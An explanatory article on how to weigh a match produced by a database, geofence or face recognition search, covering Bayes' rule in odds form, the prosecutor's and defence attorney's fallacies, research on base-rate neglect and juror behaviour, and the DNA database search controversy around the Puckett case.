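# Base rates and evidential weight when a database search produces a suspect

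## How a search produces a suspect, and the probability needed to judge it

In a suspect-generating search, police who do not yet suspect anyone search many people's records for those who fit some trace of a crime, such as a place and time, a photograph or a stain. Whoever fits comes under suspicion for that reason alone. How strongly the fit points to that person depends on how rarely an innocent person would fit and how many people could have committed the crime. Reports of a match often give only the first figure, and a reader without the second can misjudge the chance of innocence by a factor of thousands.

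Police run such searches on phone locations, faces and DNA. A geofence warrant orders a company to disclose the devices that were in a given area at a given time. Face recognition software compares a photograph of an unknown person (the probe) with a collection of stored photographs (the gallery) and ranks the stored faces by their similarity to the probe. A DNA database search compares the profile from a crime stain with the stored profiles of named people. A match to someone whom nobody otherwise suspected is called a cold hit. All these searches produce co-occurrence evidence, which is evidence that a person, phone or pattern coincides with the crime in place, time or appearance.

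### Two orders of investigation

In the more familiar kind of case, police suspect someone first and then test that person's DNA. Balding (2016), in *Evaluating DNA evidence*, a set of course notes on forensic genetics, compares two assault cases. In the first, the victim recognises the attacker and names him. The named man has injuries that fit the victim's account and no convincing alibi, and his DNA profile matches the crime profile. In the second, the victim saw nothing useful, so investigators compare the crime profile with many people's profiles until one matches. That man lives in another part of the country, has a good alibi, and nothing else links him to the assault. Although the DNA result may be identical in both cases, Balding thinks the first looks overwhelming and the second needs careful judgement, and the difference comes entirely from the other evidence.

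Geofence warrants are designed for the second order. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) describes their goal as "to find out who was there and so who might have done it", and notes that police who already have a suspect usually have better methods, such as asking for that one person's location data. In *Chatrie*, officers investigating a 2019 credit union robbery in Virginia asked Google for every phone within 150 metres, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. They narrowed the list in stages and ended with three names.

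It matters whether the suspicion or the match came first, because a match found by searching is the reason for the suspicion and cannot also confirm it. The Royal Statistical Society's *Communicating and Interpreting Statistical Evidence*, a guide for lawyers and expert witnesses, gives the example of a handwriting examiner who finds reasonable agreement between a short note and a suspect's handwriting, and reports that he "probably" wrote it. She may know of strong circumstantial evidence against him, which should not affect her comparison, and may have started, without noticing, from a high probability that he was the writer. She would have started from a lower probability if he had been just one of many people the police screened.

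### Bayes' rule in odds form

The base rate is how common something is in the population before the new evidence is considered. For a crime with one offender, it is one divided by the number of people who could have committed it. The chance-match probability is the probability that a given innocent person would match. The two are easy to confuse because both are proportions of a population. Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, illustrate the difference by asking how likely a woman named Joan is to be a lawyer, if she has a briefcase and her job is in a tall building. The share of women in the building who are lawyers is a base rate, and the share who own briefcases corresponds to the chance-match probability.

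The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the person is the culprit than if they are not. When the culprit is certain to match, it equals 1 divided by the chance-match probability. But a culprit may fail to match because the camera caught a poor image or the phone was off. If the culprit had an 80% chance of matching and an innocent person had a 1 in 10,000 chance, the likelihood ratio would be 0.8 ÷ 0.0001, or 8,000.

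Odds make the rest of the arithmetic short. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance in favour for every four against, a probability of 1 in 5. The prior odds are the odds that the person is the culprit before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. Bayes' rule connects them:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Or in symbols, with C for "this person is the culprit", M for "this person matches", and the upright bar for "given":

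P(C | M) / P(not C | M) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(M | C) / P(M | not C)]

### One culprit among a million people

Suppose one person among 1,000,000 committed a crime, and no evidence yet makes any of them more likely than the others to be the culprit. The culprit is certain to match the trace, and each innocent person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching. Investigators find someone who matches.

- Prior odds: 1 to 999,999.
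- Likelihood ratio: 1 ÷ (1/10,000) = 10,000.
- Posterior odds: 10,000 to 999,999, or about 1 to 100.

Odds of 1 to 100 are a probability of 1 in 101, just under 1%. Counting people gives the same answer without the formula:

| | Culprit | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 1 | about 100 | about 101 |
| No match | 0 | about 999,899 | about 999,899 |
| Total | 1 | 999,999 | 1,000,000 |

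The matching person is one of about 101 people in the top row, and only one of them did it. The match, with its likelihood ratio of 10,000, raised the probability that this person did it from one in a million to about one in a hundred, which is still low because the starting probability was so low.

Balding reaches the general formula by way of an imaginary island. It has 101 inhabitants, all equally under suspicion, and about 1 person in 100 has some rare trait. The culprit has it and so does the suspect. Among the other 100 islanders we should expect one more person with the trait, so the probability that the suspect is guilty is one half. With N people other than the suspect and a chance-match probability of p, the probability of guilt is 1/(1 + N × p). If p stays at 1 in 10,000, everything depends on N:

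| Other people who could have done it | Probability that the matching person is the culprit |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% |

To reach 99% with a million possible culprits, the chance-match probability would have to be about 1 in 99 million.

These figures assume that p is known exactly and that nobody makes mistakes, and relaxing either assumption lowers them. The effects of uncertainty about p do not cancel out. On Balding's island, if p is 0.01 give or take 0.005, the probability of guilt falls from 50% to 44%. Laboratory errors also add to the matches that occur by coincidence. If a laboratory wrongly reported a match for 1 innocent person in 1,000, then in the million-person example errors would produce about 1,000 false matches, compared with 100 from coincidence. Quoting only the 1 in 10,000 figure would then be close to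 meaningless.

Medical screening has the same structure. The Council of the Inns of Court and Royal Statistical Society's *RSS Guide to Statistics and Probability for Advocates* (2019) gives an example of 1,000 people, 10 of them ill, and a test that misses 20% of the ill and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy. The test flags 8 ill people and 99 healthy ones, so someone who tests positive has about a 7% chance of being ill. Doctors who saw such figures often answered 80%. Giving the base rate too little weight in this way is called base-rate neglect.

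### The prosecutor's fallacy and the defence attorney's fallacy

The prosecutor's fallacy is to mistake the chance that an innocent person would match for the chance that a matching person is innocent. In the million-person example, someone making this mistake would argue that because only 1 innocent person in 10,000 would match, there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the matching man is innocent, and he is therefore 99.99% certain to be guilty. The actual chance that he is innocent is 100 in 101.

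Thompson and Schumann named the error. One of them had talked to an experienced deputy district attorney, who held that if 10% of people share the culprit's blood type, a defendant who has it is 90% likely to be guilty. By the same logic, if all lawyers and 10% of people overall own a briefcase, any man with a briefcase is 90% likely to be a lawyer. The probability of guilt after a blood type match depends on the probability before it. If that was 20% based on the other evidence, the match raises it to 71%.

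A witness may properly testify that a match would have a probability of one in a billion if someone else left the stain, but it is the prosecutor's fallacy to testify that there is a one in a billion probability that someone else left it. A guide from the Council of the Inns of Court and the Royal Statistical Society describes this error in the English rape case *R v Doheny*. An expert put the chance of finding the DNA and blood-group features at about 1 in 40 million, then gave the same number when the prosecution asked how likely it was to be anybody other than Doheny. The Court of Appeal allowed the appeal. The guide also gives an older example from poker. An honest dealer has about a 1 in 72,000 chance of dealing himself a straight flush, but if the Archbishop of Canterbury does so, nobody concludes that the chance he is honest is 1 in 72,000.

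The damage the fallacy does depends largely on how the police found the suspect. In *McDaniel v. Brown* (2010, full text on FindLaw), the chance-match probability was 1 in 3,000,000, and the prosecutor told the jury it could be "99.999967 percent sure". Brown lived in the same trailer park as the victim, knew her family, and wore clothes broadly like those she described. Suppose this evidence left 1,000 other possible men, none related to him. The chance that one of them was the source would be about 1 in 3,000, so the prosecutor's figure was far too strong, but the case was still strong. (For brothers, a second expert put the chance that at least one of two would match at 1 in 132.) If a database search had instead produced a suspect with the same profile, with a million other possible culprits and no further evidence, the probability that he was the source would be 75%. The US Supreme Court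 acknowledged the fallacy in Brown's trial but held that the evidence as a whole supported the verdict.

Thompson and Schumann got their example of the opposite mistake, the defence attorney's fallacy, from a defence lawyer. The fallacy is to treat a match as worthless because many other people would match too. If 1% of a city of a million share the blood type, the argument goes, the defendant is just one of 10,000. But there is no other evidence against nearly all of those 10,000 people. In the earlier million-person example, the match reduces the possible suspects from a million to about 101. Suppose a second, independent piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 points to the same man. On its own it would leave the odds at about 1 to 1,000, but combined with the match it brings them to 10 to 1, a probability of 91%.

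Anyone who applies the figure of 1 in 101 where its assumption fails also commits this fallacy. Balding points out that dividing by the number of expected matches is valid only if, leaving the match aside, everyone in the population was equally likely to be the culprit. He instead gives each other person a weight, which is how likely that person is to be the culprit, relative to the suspect, on all the other evidence. The sum of the weights then replaces N. For example, suppose 1,000 of the million people live near the scene, and each of them is 1,000 times as likely to be the culprit as someone who lives further away. If the matching man is one of the 1,000, the weights sum to about 2,000 and his probability of guilt is about 83%. If he lives far away, the weights sum to about 2,000,000 and the same match gives a probability of about 1 in 201.

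Either side can make either mistake, despite the names. *The Prosecutor’s Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) notes that defence lawyers have also used the prosecutor's fallacy to argue for innocence.

### Whom to count

N in the formula comes from the relevant pool, which is everyone who could have committed the crime, given what is known apart from the match. The searched set is the group whose records the police searched. The two groups can differ widely, and most readers of a search result will have heard only about the searched set.

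Balding suggests that the pool might often be everyone aged 16 to 65 who lives within an hour's drive of the scene, or every adult male resident of the country. The exact boundary matters less than it seems if the weights are sensible. For a crime in Marrakesh, the pool could include the residents of Pyongyang, but each would have a weight so close to zero that leaving them out would change almost nothing. The searched set depends on who has a record, so a search cannot find a culprit who has no profile in the database. In March 2016 the UK's national DNA database held profiles of over 5 million people, 80% of them men.

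Suppose the police in the million-person example hold the records of only 10,000 people, the culprit is no more likely than anyone else to be in the database, and the search returns exactly one match. The probability that the matching person is the culprit is 1 in 100, because about 99 of the 990,000 unsearched people would also match by coincidence. An analyst who mistakes the database for the whole pool of possible culprits will wrongly conclude that the matching person is certainly guilty, because the search has cleared everyone else in it. Clearing those 9,999 people raises the probability only from 1 in 101 to 1 in 100, and database size usually has a similarly small effect in DNA cases.

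Phone searches can also miss people in the relevant pool. Witnesses and camera footage suggested that the robber in *Chatrie* was talking on a phone, which gave the police some reason to expect him in Google's records. A robber who left his phone at home, or who had never switched on Google's location service, would have been in the relevant pool but not in the searched set.

### Source, presence and guilt

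The discussion so far has treated the culprit and the person who left the trace as the same person. In real cases, a person may have left the trace, been at the scene or committed the crime, and each of these needs its own probability. The Supreme Court warned in *McDaniel v. Brown* that, even after avoiding the prosecutor's fallacy, equating the probability that someone is the source of the DNA with the probability of guilt is a further error, unless guilt is the only possible explanation for the DNA being there. If a man is 99% likely to have left a stain, and whoever left it is 50% likely to have committed the crime, then he is about 50% likely to be guilty.

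Forensic scientists use a finer scale. The University of Dundee's *Hierarchy of propositions* lists pairs of competing claims at the offence, activity, source and sub-source levels. "The defendant committed murder" is an offence-level claim. "The defendant kicked the claimant" is an activity-level claim, and the University of Dundee's *Activity level propositions* explains that it leaves open whether the kick was lawful. Source-level claims are about whose blood or semen it is, and sub-source claims are only about whose DNA it is.

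A likelihood ratio calculated for one level does not carry over to another. The Royal Statistical Society imagines a robber who ties a woman's wrists with a pair of tights from her bedroom floor. She had worn them in a busy pub the evening before. If DNA on the tights matches a suspect, the likelihood ratio could be in the millions or billions for whether the DNA is his, but dramatically lower for whether he tied her wrists, since he may have brushed against her in the pub.

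A geofence result is even further from establishing guilt. Google's data could place a phone to within about 20 metres, but someone must still show who was carrying it and what that person was doing there. The officers in *Chatrie* told the magistrate that the same data might lead them to witnesses. With a face match, someone must first show that the person in the probe image is the person in the gallery photograph. Whether the person in the probe committed the crime is a separate question, and the footage may or may not make the answer obvious.

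### The task in order

An analyst or an AI assistant that has to weigh a match can work through these steps:

1. State the proposition. Decide whether the question is who left the trace, who was present or who is guilty, and write down the alternative as well.
2. Size the relevant pool, using everything known apart from the match. A range is better than a falsely exact number. In the example above, a pool of 100,000 rather than 1,000,000 changes the answer from about 1% to about 9%.
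3. Estimate the likelihood ratio for that proposition. Allow for a true culprit who fails to match and for mistakes that implicate an innocent person.
4. Combine the match with the other evidence, first checking that the items are independent. Two friends who saw the crime together and talked it over afterwards add little to each other's statements.
5. Report the likelihood ratio, the pool and what remains unknown, so that a reader who disagrees with one of them can change it. The Royal Statistical Society accepts posterior probabilities as advice to investigators if the prior is explicit and realistic. At trial it wants the expert to offer a likelihood ratio and generally to leave the prior to the court.
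6. Decide what the result justifies. Posterior odds of 1 to 100 make a lead, which is a reason to inquire further and not, by itself, a reason to arrest anyone.
7. Test the reports for calibration, by checking them against cases where the truth is known. Evidence to which the analyst assigns a likelihood ratio of 10 should turn up ten times as often for true matches as for false ones.

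## Do people give a match too much weight?

Investigators seem to give a match too much weight, while mock jurors usually give it too little. The evidence on mock jurors is much better than the evidence on investigators. Both lines of research grew out of laboratory work in the 1970s on how people use base rates.

### The taxi problem

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran the first controlled experiments on base-rate neglect, published in 1973. They showed participants short personality sketches of people drawn from a group of known make-up, such as 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and asked which profession each person probably had. Bar-Hillel (1977) recounts in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* that participants responded to how well the sketch fitted each profession but almost ignored the sizes of the two groups.

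Kahneman and Tversky also devised the taxi problem. In Bar-Hillel's version, 85% of a city's cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. One night a cab hits someone and drives off, and a witness says it was Green. The court finds that in such light the witness names either colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Green? (Many versions swap the colours, which makes no difference to the results.)

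Out of every 100 cabs, this witness would call 12 of the 15 Green ones and 17 of the 85 Blue ones "Green". So 12 of the 29 cabs called "Green", or 41%, would be Green. In odds form, prior odds of 15 to 85 times a likelihood ratio of 4 give posterior odds of 12 to 17.

Bar-Hillel put the problem to 52 people. Their median answer was 80%, the witness's accuracy, and 36% of them gave exactly that figure. Only about 10% gave an answer near the correct 41%. The pattern held when researchers changed the order of the information, had the witness name the more common colour, or replaced the numbers with phrases such as "most of the cabs". In one study by Lyon and Slovic, people chose between written arguments that only the base rate mattered, that only the witness mattered, or, correctly, that both did. Half chose the witness-only argument.

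People in Bar-Hillel's study used two uncertain reports together but still left out the base rate, so the error isn't explained by a complete inability to combine uncertain facts. The study added another witness, correct 70% of the time, who said the cab was Blue. Nearly all of the 27 people who answered put the chance of Green between 50% and 60%, roughly midway between what each witness implied. The base rate brings the correct answer down to 23%. When both witnesses said Green, 24 of 29 people answered 75%, again the midpoint. Bayes' rule gives 62%, or 90% if the two colours had been equally common.

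Bar-Hillel concluded that people ignore base rates because they think them irrelevant. In her account, people rank information by how relevant it seems, let the more relevant item dominate, and combine items only when they seem equally relevant. Information seems more relevant if it concerns the particular case rather than a population, or if it appears to describe a cause. She tested the idea with about 45 problems and 1,500 people, most of them applicants to the Hebrew University who answered during their entrance exams and so had good reason to try.

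Two of the problems kept the taxi numbers and changed the story. In one, a pumping station has two motors, and motor A has caused 85% of past breakdowns. After a new breakdown, a device that is right 80% of the time identifies motor B as the cause. The base rate looks like a fact about the motors themselves, and the median answer among 39 people was 40%. In the other, the injured pedestrian did not see the cab but heard an intercom, which 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue cabs have. Both the evidence and the base rate look like bare statistics, and the median among 35 people was 48%. Changing the story did not reliably make people use the base rate, however. Across five stories built like the motor problem, the medians ranged from 38% to 75%. The journal version, *The base-rate fallacy in probability judgments* (1980), still argues that people favor competing information over base rates when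 the base rates seem merely coincidental and the competing information seems specific or causal.

If this is right, how a match is reported should matter a good deal. "The system identified this man" resembles the witness's statement, while "One person in 10,000 would fit this trace, and he is one of them" is closer to the intercom.

### Koehler's objections

Koehler (1996), in *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered*, argued that psychologists had overstated the fallacy, partly because their experiments do not show people routinely ignoring base rates. People almost always use them to some degree, even in the lawyer and engineer problem, and the degree depends on how the task is designed and how people picture it. Koehler found that people give base rates more weight when they have learned them through experience. An officer who has followed up 200 face recognition alerts and seen most of them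 come to nothing would therefore probably give the base rate more weight than someone who has only read it in a report.

He also questioned whether the supposed errors were real. Few tasks fit the textbook framework well enough to show that a departure from Bayes' rule is a mistake, because people may be making assumptions that the experimenter did not. The taxi problem gives the share of Green cabs in the whole city, but Green cabs may be more common where the accident happened. Bar-Hillel herself had accepted that a local base rate could properly replace the city-wide one. The right answer would be 80% only if half the cabs in that area were Green.

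Koehler objected that experiments give participants a base rate that is true by definition. Outside the laboratory, base rates are often unreliable, and someone must first decide which one applies. He wanted research on realistic decisions instead of more word problems. Gigerenzer (1991) had already argued that base-rate neglect can be made to disappear. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), a reply to Koehler, called his critique persuasive but perhaps overstated, and defended both laboratory experiments and Bayes' rule as a standard.

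The critique is partly right about searches that generate a suspect. Investigators aren't told the size of the relevant pool, so two sensible people can interpret the same match differently. But we can work out what each of them must be assuming. Someone who takes a match with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 to mean an 80% chance of guilt is in effect assuming a pool of about 2,500 other people. That assumption is very hard to defend if the crime took place in a large city and nothing else narrows the pool.

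### Mock jurors and match statistics

Experiments in which people read about a criminal case and judge the defendant are the closest thing to the realistic research Koehler wanted. Thompson and Schumann ran two such experiments when they described the prosecutor's fallacy and the defence attorney's fallacy.

In one experiment, 144 undergraduates read about a liquor store robbery by a man in a ski mask. Police stopped a man nearby whose height, weight and clothing fitted the clerk's description, and found the mask and the money in a bin close by. On average, the students put the probability of his guilt at 25%. They then learned that his hair was indistinguishable from a hair inside the mask, a match that would be expected for 2% of people. Their average estimate rose to 63%, whereas applying Bayes' rule to each student's starting figure gave an average of 93%. About 13% of the students answered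 exactly 98%, which is the prosecutor's fallacy, and another 12.5% kept their starting figure, which is the defence attorney's fallacy. How the expert worded the 2% figure affected how many students committed each fallacy.

The students might have looked too cautious only because their starting figures were too high, since people tend to avoid the bottom of a scale. Thompson and Schumann therefore supplied the starting figure in their other experiment. In its scenario, a murder victim had wounded the killer, who left blood of a type found in 1 person in 100. A detective noticed a bandage on a neighbour of the victim and put the chance of his guilt at 10%. The neighbour turned out to have the rare blood type, which should have raised the figure to 92%. The 73 students raised it to 28% on average.

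These students had also read an argument for each fallacy, and 68% accepted the one that favoured the defence, while 29% accepted the one that favoured the prosecution. Only 16 students saw that both were wrong. Two thirds said at least once that the detective should not change his estimate at all. Even among the 37 who had so far read only the prosecution's argument, 18 said this, perhaps because they sensed a flaw in the argument and dismissed the evidence as well.

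Other studies have mostly found the same. *Probabilistic Scientific Evidence* reports two experiments, with 233 and 223 mock jurors, in which people underused the statistics and showed no sign of the prosecutor's fallacy. In *Statistics in the Jury Box* (2007), members of a jury pool considered mitochondrial DNA evidence in a robbery case, and their reasoning errors favoured the defence more often than the prosecution. Nance and Morris, in *Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence*, also found that jurors tend to undervalue a match. When it had any effect, telling jurors about fairly high laboratory error rates oddly made them more willing to convict.

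The early studies that found underweighting, however, calculated the "right" answer as if laboratories never made mistakes, as Thompson, Kaasa and Peterson (2013) point out in *Do Jurors Give Appropriate Weight to Forensic Identification Evidence?* A mock juror who suspected a mistake would have been right to give the match less weight. This can explain only part of the gap, because 28% would be the right answer in the blood type case only if an innocent neighbour had about a 29% chance of being reported as a match. Three later studies allowed for laboratory error and still found underweighting, but according to Thompson and colleagues, the design of these studies made it hard for anyone to answer above the Bayesian figure. If Bayes' rule gives 99%, for example, a juror using a scale that ends at 100% can overshoot by only one percentage point.

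Thompson and colleagues then ran two experiments on DNA evidence, first with undergraduates and then with members of a county jury pool. Overall, people's judgements were close to what Bayes' rule requires, and they adjusted both their estimates of guilt and their verdicts sensibly for the risk of a false report. But they overvalued the match when a false report was much more likely than a coincidental match. In such cases the likelihood ratio depends almost entirely on the laboratory's error rate, so a juror who thinks only about coincidence will give the match far too much weight.

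### Reluctance to convict on bare statistics

Even jurors who get the probability right may not act on it. *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* (Tripp, 2010) describes a 1992 study in which the psychologist Gary Wells gave mock jurors a civil case. A bus had killed a colour-blind woman's dog, and she could not say whether the bus was blue or grey. Some jurors heard that the Blue Bus Company ran 80% of the buses on that road. Others heard from an attendant at a nearby weigh station, who had logged a blue bus shortly before the accident and whose log was right 80% of the time. Both groups put the probability that a blue bus killed the dog at about 80%, well above the 50% that a civil case requires. But jurors who heard the attendant's evidence were far more likely to find the company liable. This gap between probability and verdict is known as the Wells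 effect.

Wells thought that evidence sways a verdict only if the juror's view of what happened affects whether they believe the evidence. If a grey bus killed the dog, the attendant's log was wrong, but the traffic figures are correct whichever bus did it. Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé tested this explanation in 1999 and rejected it. They found more support for the idea that jurors are reluctant to find against a defendant they can easily imagine being innocent, although this explained only part of the effect. When they replaced the human witness with a computer program that gave a conclusion about the company's liability, people accepted the conclusion just as readily. So jurors do not treat evidence as a bare statistic just because a machine produced it.

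Jurors' verdicts can also diverge from their probability estimates after a cold hit, a DNA match found by searching a database. *Trawling Genetic Databases* (Scurich and John, 2011) compared a cold hit with a match that confirmed an existing suspicion. Mock jurors were less likely to convict after the cold hit, even though they gave the same probability of guilt in both cases. In a follow-up study, jurors who heard the Bayesian argument about the value of such a match convicted more often, and the gap between probability and verdict shrank.

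### Reading the output of an algorithm

Investigators see a match earlier than jurors do, often when they have little other evidence. There is less research on investigators, and most of it concerns faces and fingerprints. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) cites a media investigation which found that some officers treated face recognition results as definitive when they should have treated them as leads. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray studied police use of live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. Computer Weekly reports that they found what they call a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to stop people the system had flagged, even when those people were not on the list.

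*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (August 2025) shows how people might come to give a match too much weight. In the experiment, 149 American adults compared a surveillance image from a real investigation with three candidates whom a face recognition system had supposedly found. The candidates were lookalikes from the internet, presumably all innocent. Each face carried a randomly assigned confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. Participants rated each face's similarity to the culprit on a seven-point scale, and the average rating was 4.21 for faces with the 98, 3.58 for the 90 and 3.20 for the 84. Although participants could answer "none of them", 74% picked one of the three.

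In a similar task, the experimenters replaced the scores with brief biographical details. Participants most often picked whichever man had supposedly committed similar crimes before. They were members of the public, not trained examiners, and the great majority did badly on an attention check, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

Professionals can also give a match too much weight. The same paper describes a 2012 study by Itiel Dror and colleagues, who ran fingerprint database searches and shuffled the results before examiners saw them. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top of the list and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was. An examiner's agreement with a highly ranked candidate is therefore partly due to the ranking, and it adds less evidence than an independent comparison would.

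People do not always follow a machine's advice, either. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) had people judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, with help from a system that was always right. Those who saw only its yes-or-no decision leaned towards "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs, compared with those who saw a similarity score. Yet nobody equalled the system's accuracy, so people must sometimes have rejected correct advice. Conditions were also more favourable than in a police search, because 90% of the pairs showed the same person, whereas every candidate in a police search is wrong if the culprit is not in the gallery.

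How jurors respond to a face recognition match is a newer question. *Artificial Intelligence and Jury Decision Making*, a project at Texas A&M University–San Antonio, is designed to compare their responses to a match with their responses to eyewitness and physical evidence.

### When a cautious answer is still too high

Mock jurors underweighted the match in cases where other evidence already pointed to the suspect, so this doesn't show that jurors will correct for investigators' overconfidence. In the blood type experiment, for example, the neighbour had a bandage and a starting probability of 10%, so an answer of 28% was much too low.

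Suppose instead that the police had found him by searching the blood types of all 200,000 people in the city, and that nothing else connected him to the murder. About 2,000 residents would have the same type, so the probability of his guilt would be about 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%. The argument that students wrongly accepted in the experiment would now be correct, and the same answer of 28% would be more than 500 times too high. We don't know whether jurors would say 28% in such a case, because these experiments did not test it. But people who avoid the bottom of a scale, as Thompson and Schumann suspected their students did, will struggle to give an answer as low as 0.05%.

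The Wells effect gives a defendant in this position some protection, because jurors may refuse to convict on the match alone even if they overestimate what it proves. But that finding is about verdicts, and police decide whom to question and arrest much earlier, when they may have only the match. In the studies of people reading search results, the usual mistake was to believe a match too readily.

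## Weighing a DNA match found by searching a database

With a complete DNA profile, it rarely matters how the police found the suspect. In *People v. Nelson* (California Supreme Court, 2008), police found a man by searching about 184,000 profiles, and his DNA matched the crime sample at all 15 markers (places in the genome where people differ). The court noted that multiplying the chance-match probability by 184,000 would still leave it at about 1 in 5 quintillion. But an old or damaged stain may yield only a few markers. The chance-match probability can then be high enough that the weight of the match depends on how many people the search covered and how many it left out.

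### The Puckett case

In December 1972 a man sexually assaulted and killed Diana Sylvester, a nurse in San Francisco. Felch and Dolan (2008) report in *DNA matches aren't always a lock* that a 2004 search of California's offender database linked badly deteriorated sperm from the crime to John Puckett, who was 70 and had a history of rape.

Washington Monthly's *DNA's Dirty Little Secret* (2010) describes the evidence against Puckett, who had not been a suspect in 1972. The laboratory could read only five and a half markers, when 13 was normal. His was the only match among the database's 338,000 profiles. The jury heard that a random person would have a 1 in 1.1 million chance of matching. His lawyers also wanted to tell the jury roughly how likely the search was to produce a coincidental match, which they calculated as 338,000 divided by 1.1 million, or about 1 in 3. The judge excluded that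 figure as "essentially irrelevant" and barred them from saying that a database search had first identified Puckett. The jury convicted him.

The first figure is the chance-match probability. The second, more exactly 0.31, is the average number of innocent people the search would return, which means about a 26% chance of returning at least one. Neither is the probability that Puckett was innocent. Washington Monthly calls the second figure the chance of a false match, which a reader could easily take to mean a one in three chance that Puckett was the wrong man. Calculating the probability that he was innocent requires the size of the relevant pool, which neither side's figure included.

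### Does searching weaken the match?

The defence took its figure from the National Research Council, a body that advises the US government on science. The council published two reports on DNA evidence, both of which Donnelly and Friedman (1999) describe and criticise in *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence*.

In 1992 the council warned that a search tests many hypotheses instead of one. If 1 person in 10,000 has a profile, there is about a 10% chance of finding it by coincidence among 1,000 people. The council therefore recommended using a database match only as a reason to test the suspect at further markers, and giving the jury the statistics for those further markers alone. In an example from Donnelly and Friedman, the chance-match probability is 1 in 10 million for the markers used in the search and 1 in 1 million for the further markers. The combined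 probability is 1 in 10 trillion, but the jury would hear only 1 in 1 million.

This rule discards good evidence. Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database*, pointed out that a small or degraded sample may have no further markers to test, so some prosecutions would fail despite strong DNA evidence. Puckett's might have been one of them, since the laboratory could barely read the markers it used for the search.

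The council's 1996 report let juries hear about the original match but recommended multiplying its chance-match probability by the number of profiles in the database. It compared a search to tossing twenty coins over and over. If the coins are fair, the chance that all twenty land heads on a given toss is about one in a million, but someone who keeps tossing them will eventually see it happen, and it will then be no sign that the coins are biased.

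The statistician Anders Stockmarr defended a similar correction in 1999 with a different argument, which Storvik and Egeland (2006), in *The DNA database search controversy revisited*, summarise. He objected to testing the proposition "this man is the source" when nobody would have thought of this man before the search picked him out. He preferred "the source is in the database", which an investigator could have written down beforehand. Call the number of profiles n and the chance-match probability p, and suppose the search returns exactly one match:

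- If the source is in the database, he matches, and the other n − 1 people must all fail to match. The probability is (1 − p)^(n−1).
- If the source is not in the database, any one of n innocent people could be the match while the others fail. The probability is np(1 − p)^(n−1).

Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 1/(np). For Puckett it is 3.25, compared with 1.1 million for a suspect the police already had in mind.

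Balding and Donnelly had already argued that this kind of reduction is a mistake, because the court is trying one man and not the whole database. The evidence is that he matches and that the others in the database do not. However many other people the police checked, his own match still has a likelihood ratio of 1/p. The search also makes the evidence slightly stronger, because it rules out other people who might have been the source. If everyone in the pool is equally likely to be the source, the exact ratio is:

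(1/p) × [1 + (n − 1)/(N − n)]

Here N is everyone in the relevant pool, including the matching man. (In the earlier island formula, N left him out.)

Donnelly and Friedman's best example is a database of everyone on earth. If exactly one person in it matches, and nobody has made a mistake, that person is the source. But dividing the ratio by the size of the database would make the match almost worthless as evidence. The 1996 report accepted that a search of the whole population would be conclusive, but Donnelly and Friedman say the report could not explain how this fits with its own rule.

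Balding and Donnelly also imagine police who already have a matching suspect, then search a database as a precaution and find no other match. Under the council's reasoning, this reassuring result would weaken the case, so a defence lawyer could insist on such a search for that purpose.

Donnelly and Friedman replace the coin analogy with one closer to a database search. Someone drops a biased coin into a piggy bank full of ordinary ones. You take out a handful, toss each coin 20 times, and one of them lands heads every time. The ordinary results from the other coins make it slightly more likely that you have found the biased one.

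Even so, as in the two assault cases described earlier, the overall case against a cold-hit suspect may be much weaker because there is less evidence besides the DNA match. Donnelly and Friedman add that the match can taint evidence gathered after it, for example if a witness picks out a man whom the police already believe is guilty. Both are reasons to examine the prior odds and the later evidence closely, but neither changes the likelihood ratio of the DNA match.

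Most statisticians who work on the problem have sided with Balding and Donnelly. Balding (2002) says in *The DNA database search controversy* that Stockmarr and the council were wrong. *A Bayesian network approach to the database search problem in criminal proceedings* (2012) says that the prevailing and best-supported view is that a search strengthens the case, but notes that some professional bodies were still recommending otherwise.

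### Two routes to 40%

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2 million people could have left the sperm in the Sylvester case, that they include everyone in the database, and that all were equally likely to have done so before the search. Both approaches then give the same probability that Puckett was the source:

| | Balding and Donnelly | Stockmarr |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition | Puckett is the source | The source is in the database |
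| Prior odds | 1 to 1,999,999 | 338,000 to 1,662,000 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.32 million | 3.25 |
| Posterior odds | 0.66 to 1 | 0.66 to 1 |
| Probability | 40% | 40% |

A shorter calculation gives the same answer. The search left 1,662,000 people unchecked, and on average 1.51 of them would match by coincidence. The probability is therefore 1/(1 + (N − n)p), or 1/2.51, which is 40%. If police had tested only Puckett, 1,999,999 people would have been left unchecked, with 1.82 expected matches among them, and the probability would have been 35%. So the search made the case against him a little stronger.

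The answers agree because the two propositions become the same once the search has returned exactly one match. If the source is in the database, he must be Puckett, since everyone else in it has been ruled out. Before the search, there was a 17% chance that the source was somewhere in the database, but only a 1 in 2 million chance that he was Puckett. Stockmarr's ratio is much smaller, but it multiplies prior odds that are much higher. Slooten and Meester (2012), in *Forensic identification*, show that the posterior odds agree whatever prior probabilities we give to the people in the pool. *The evidential value in the DNA database search controversy* (2003) had already proposed settling the conflict by looking at posterior odds.

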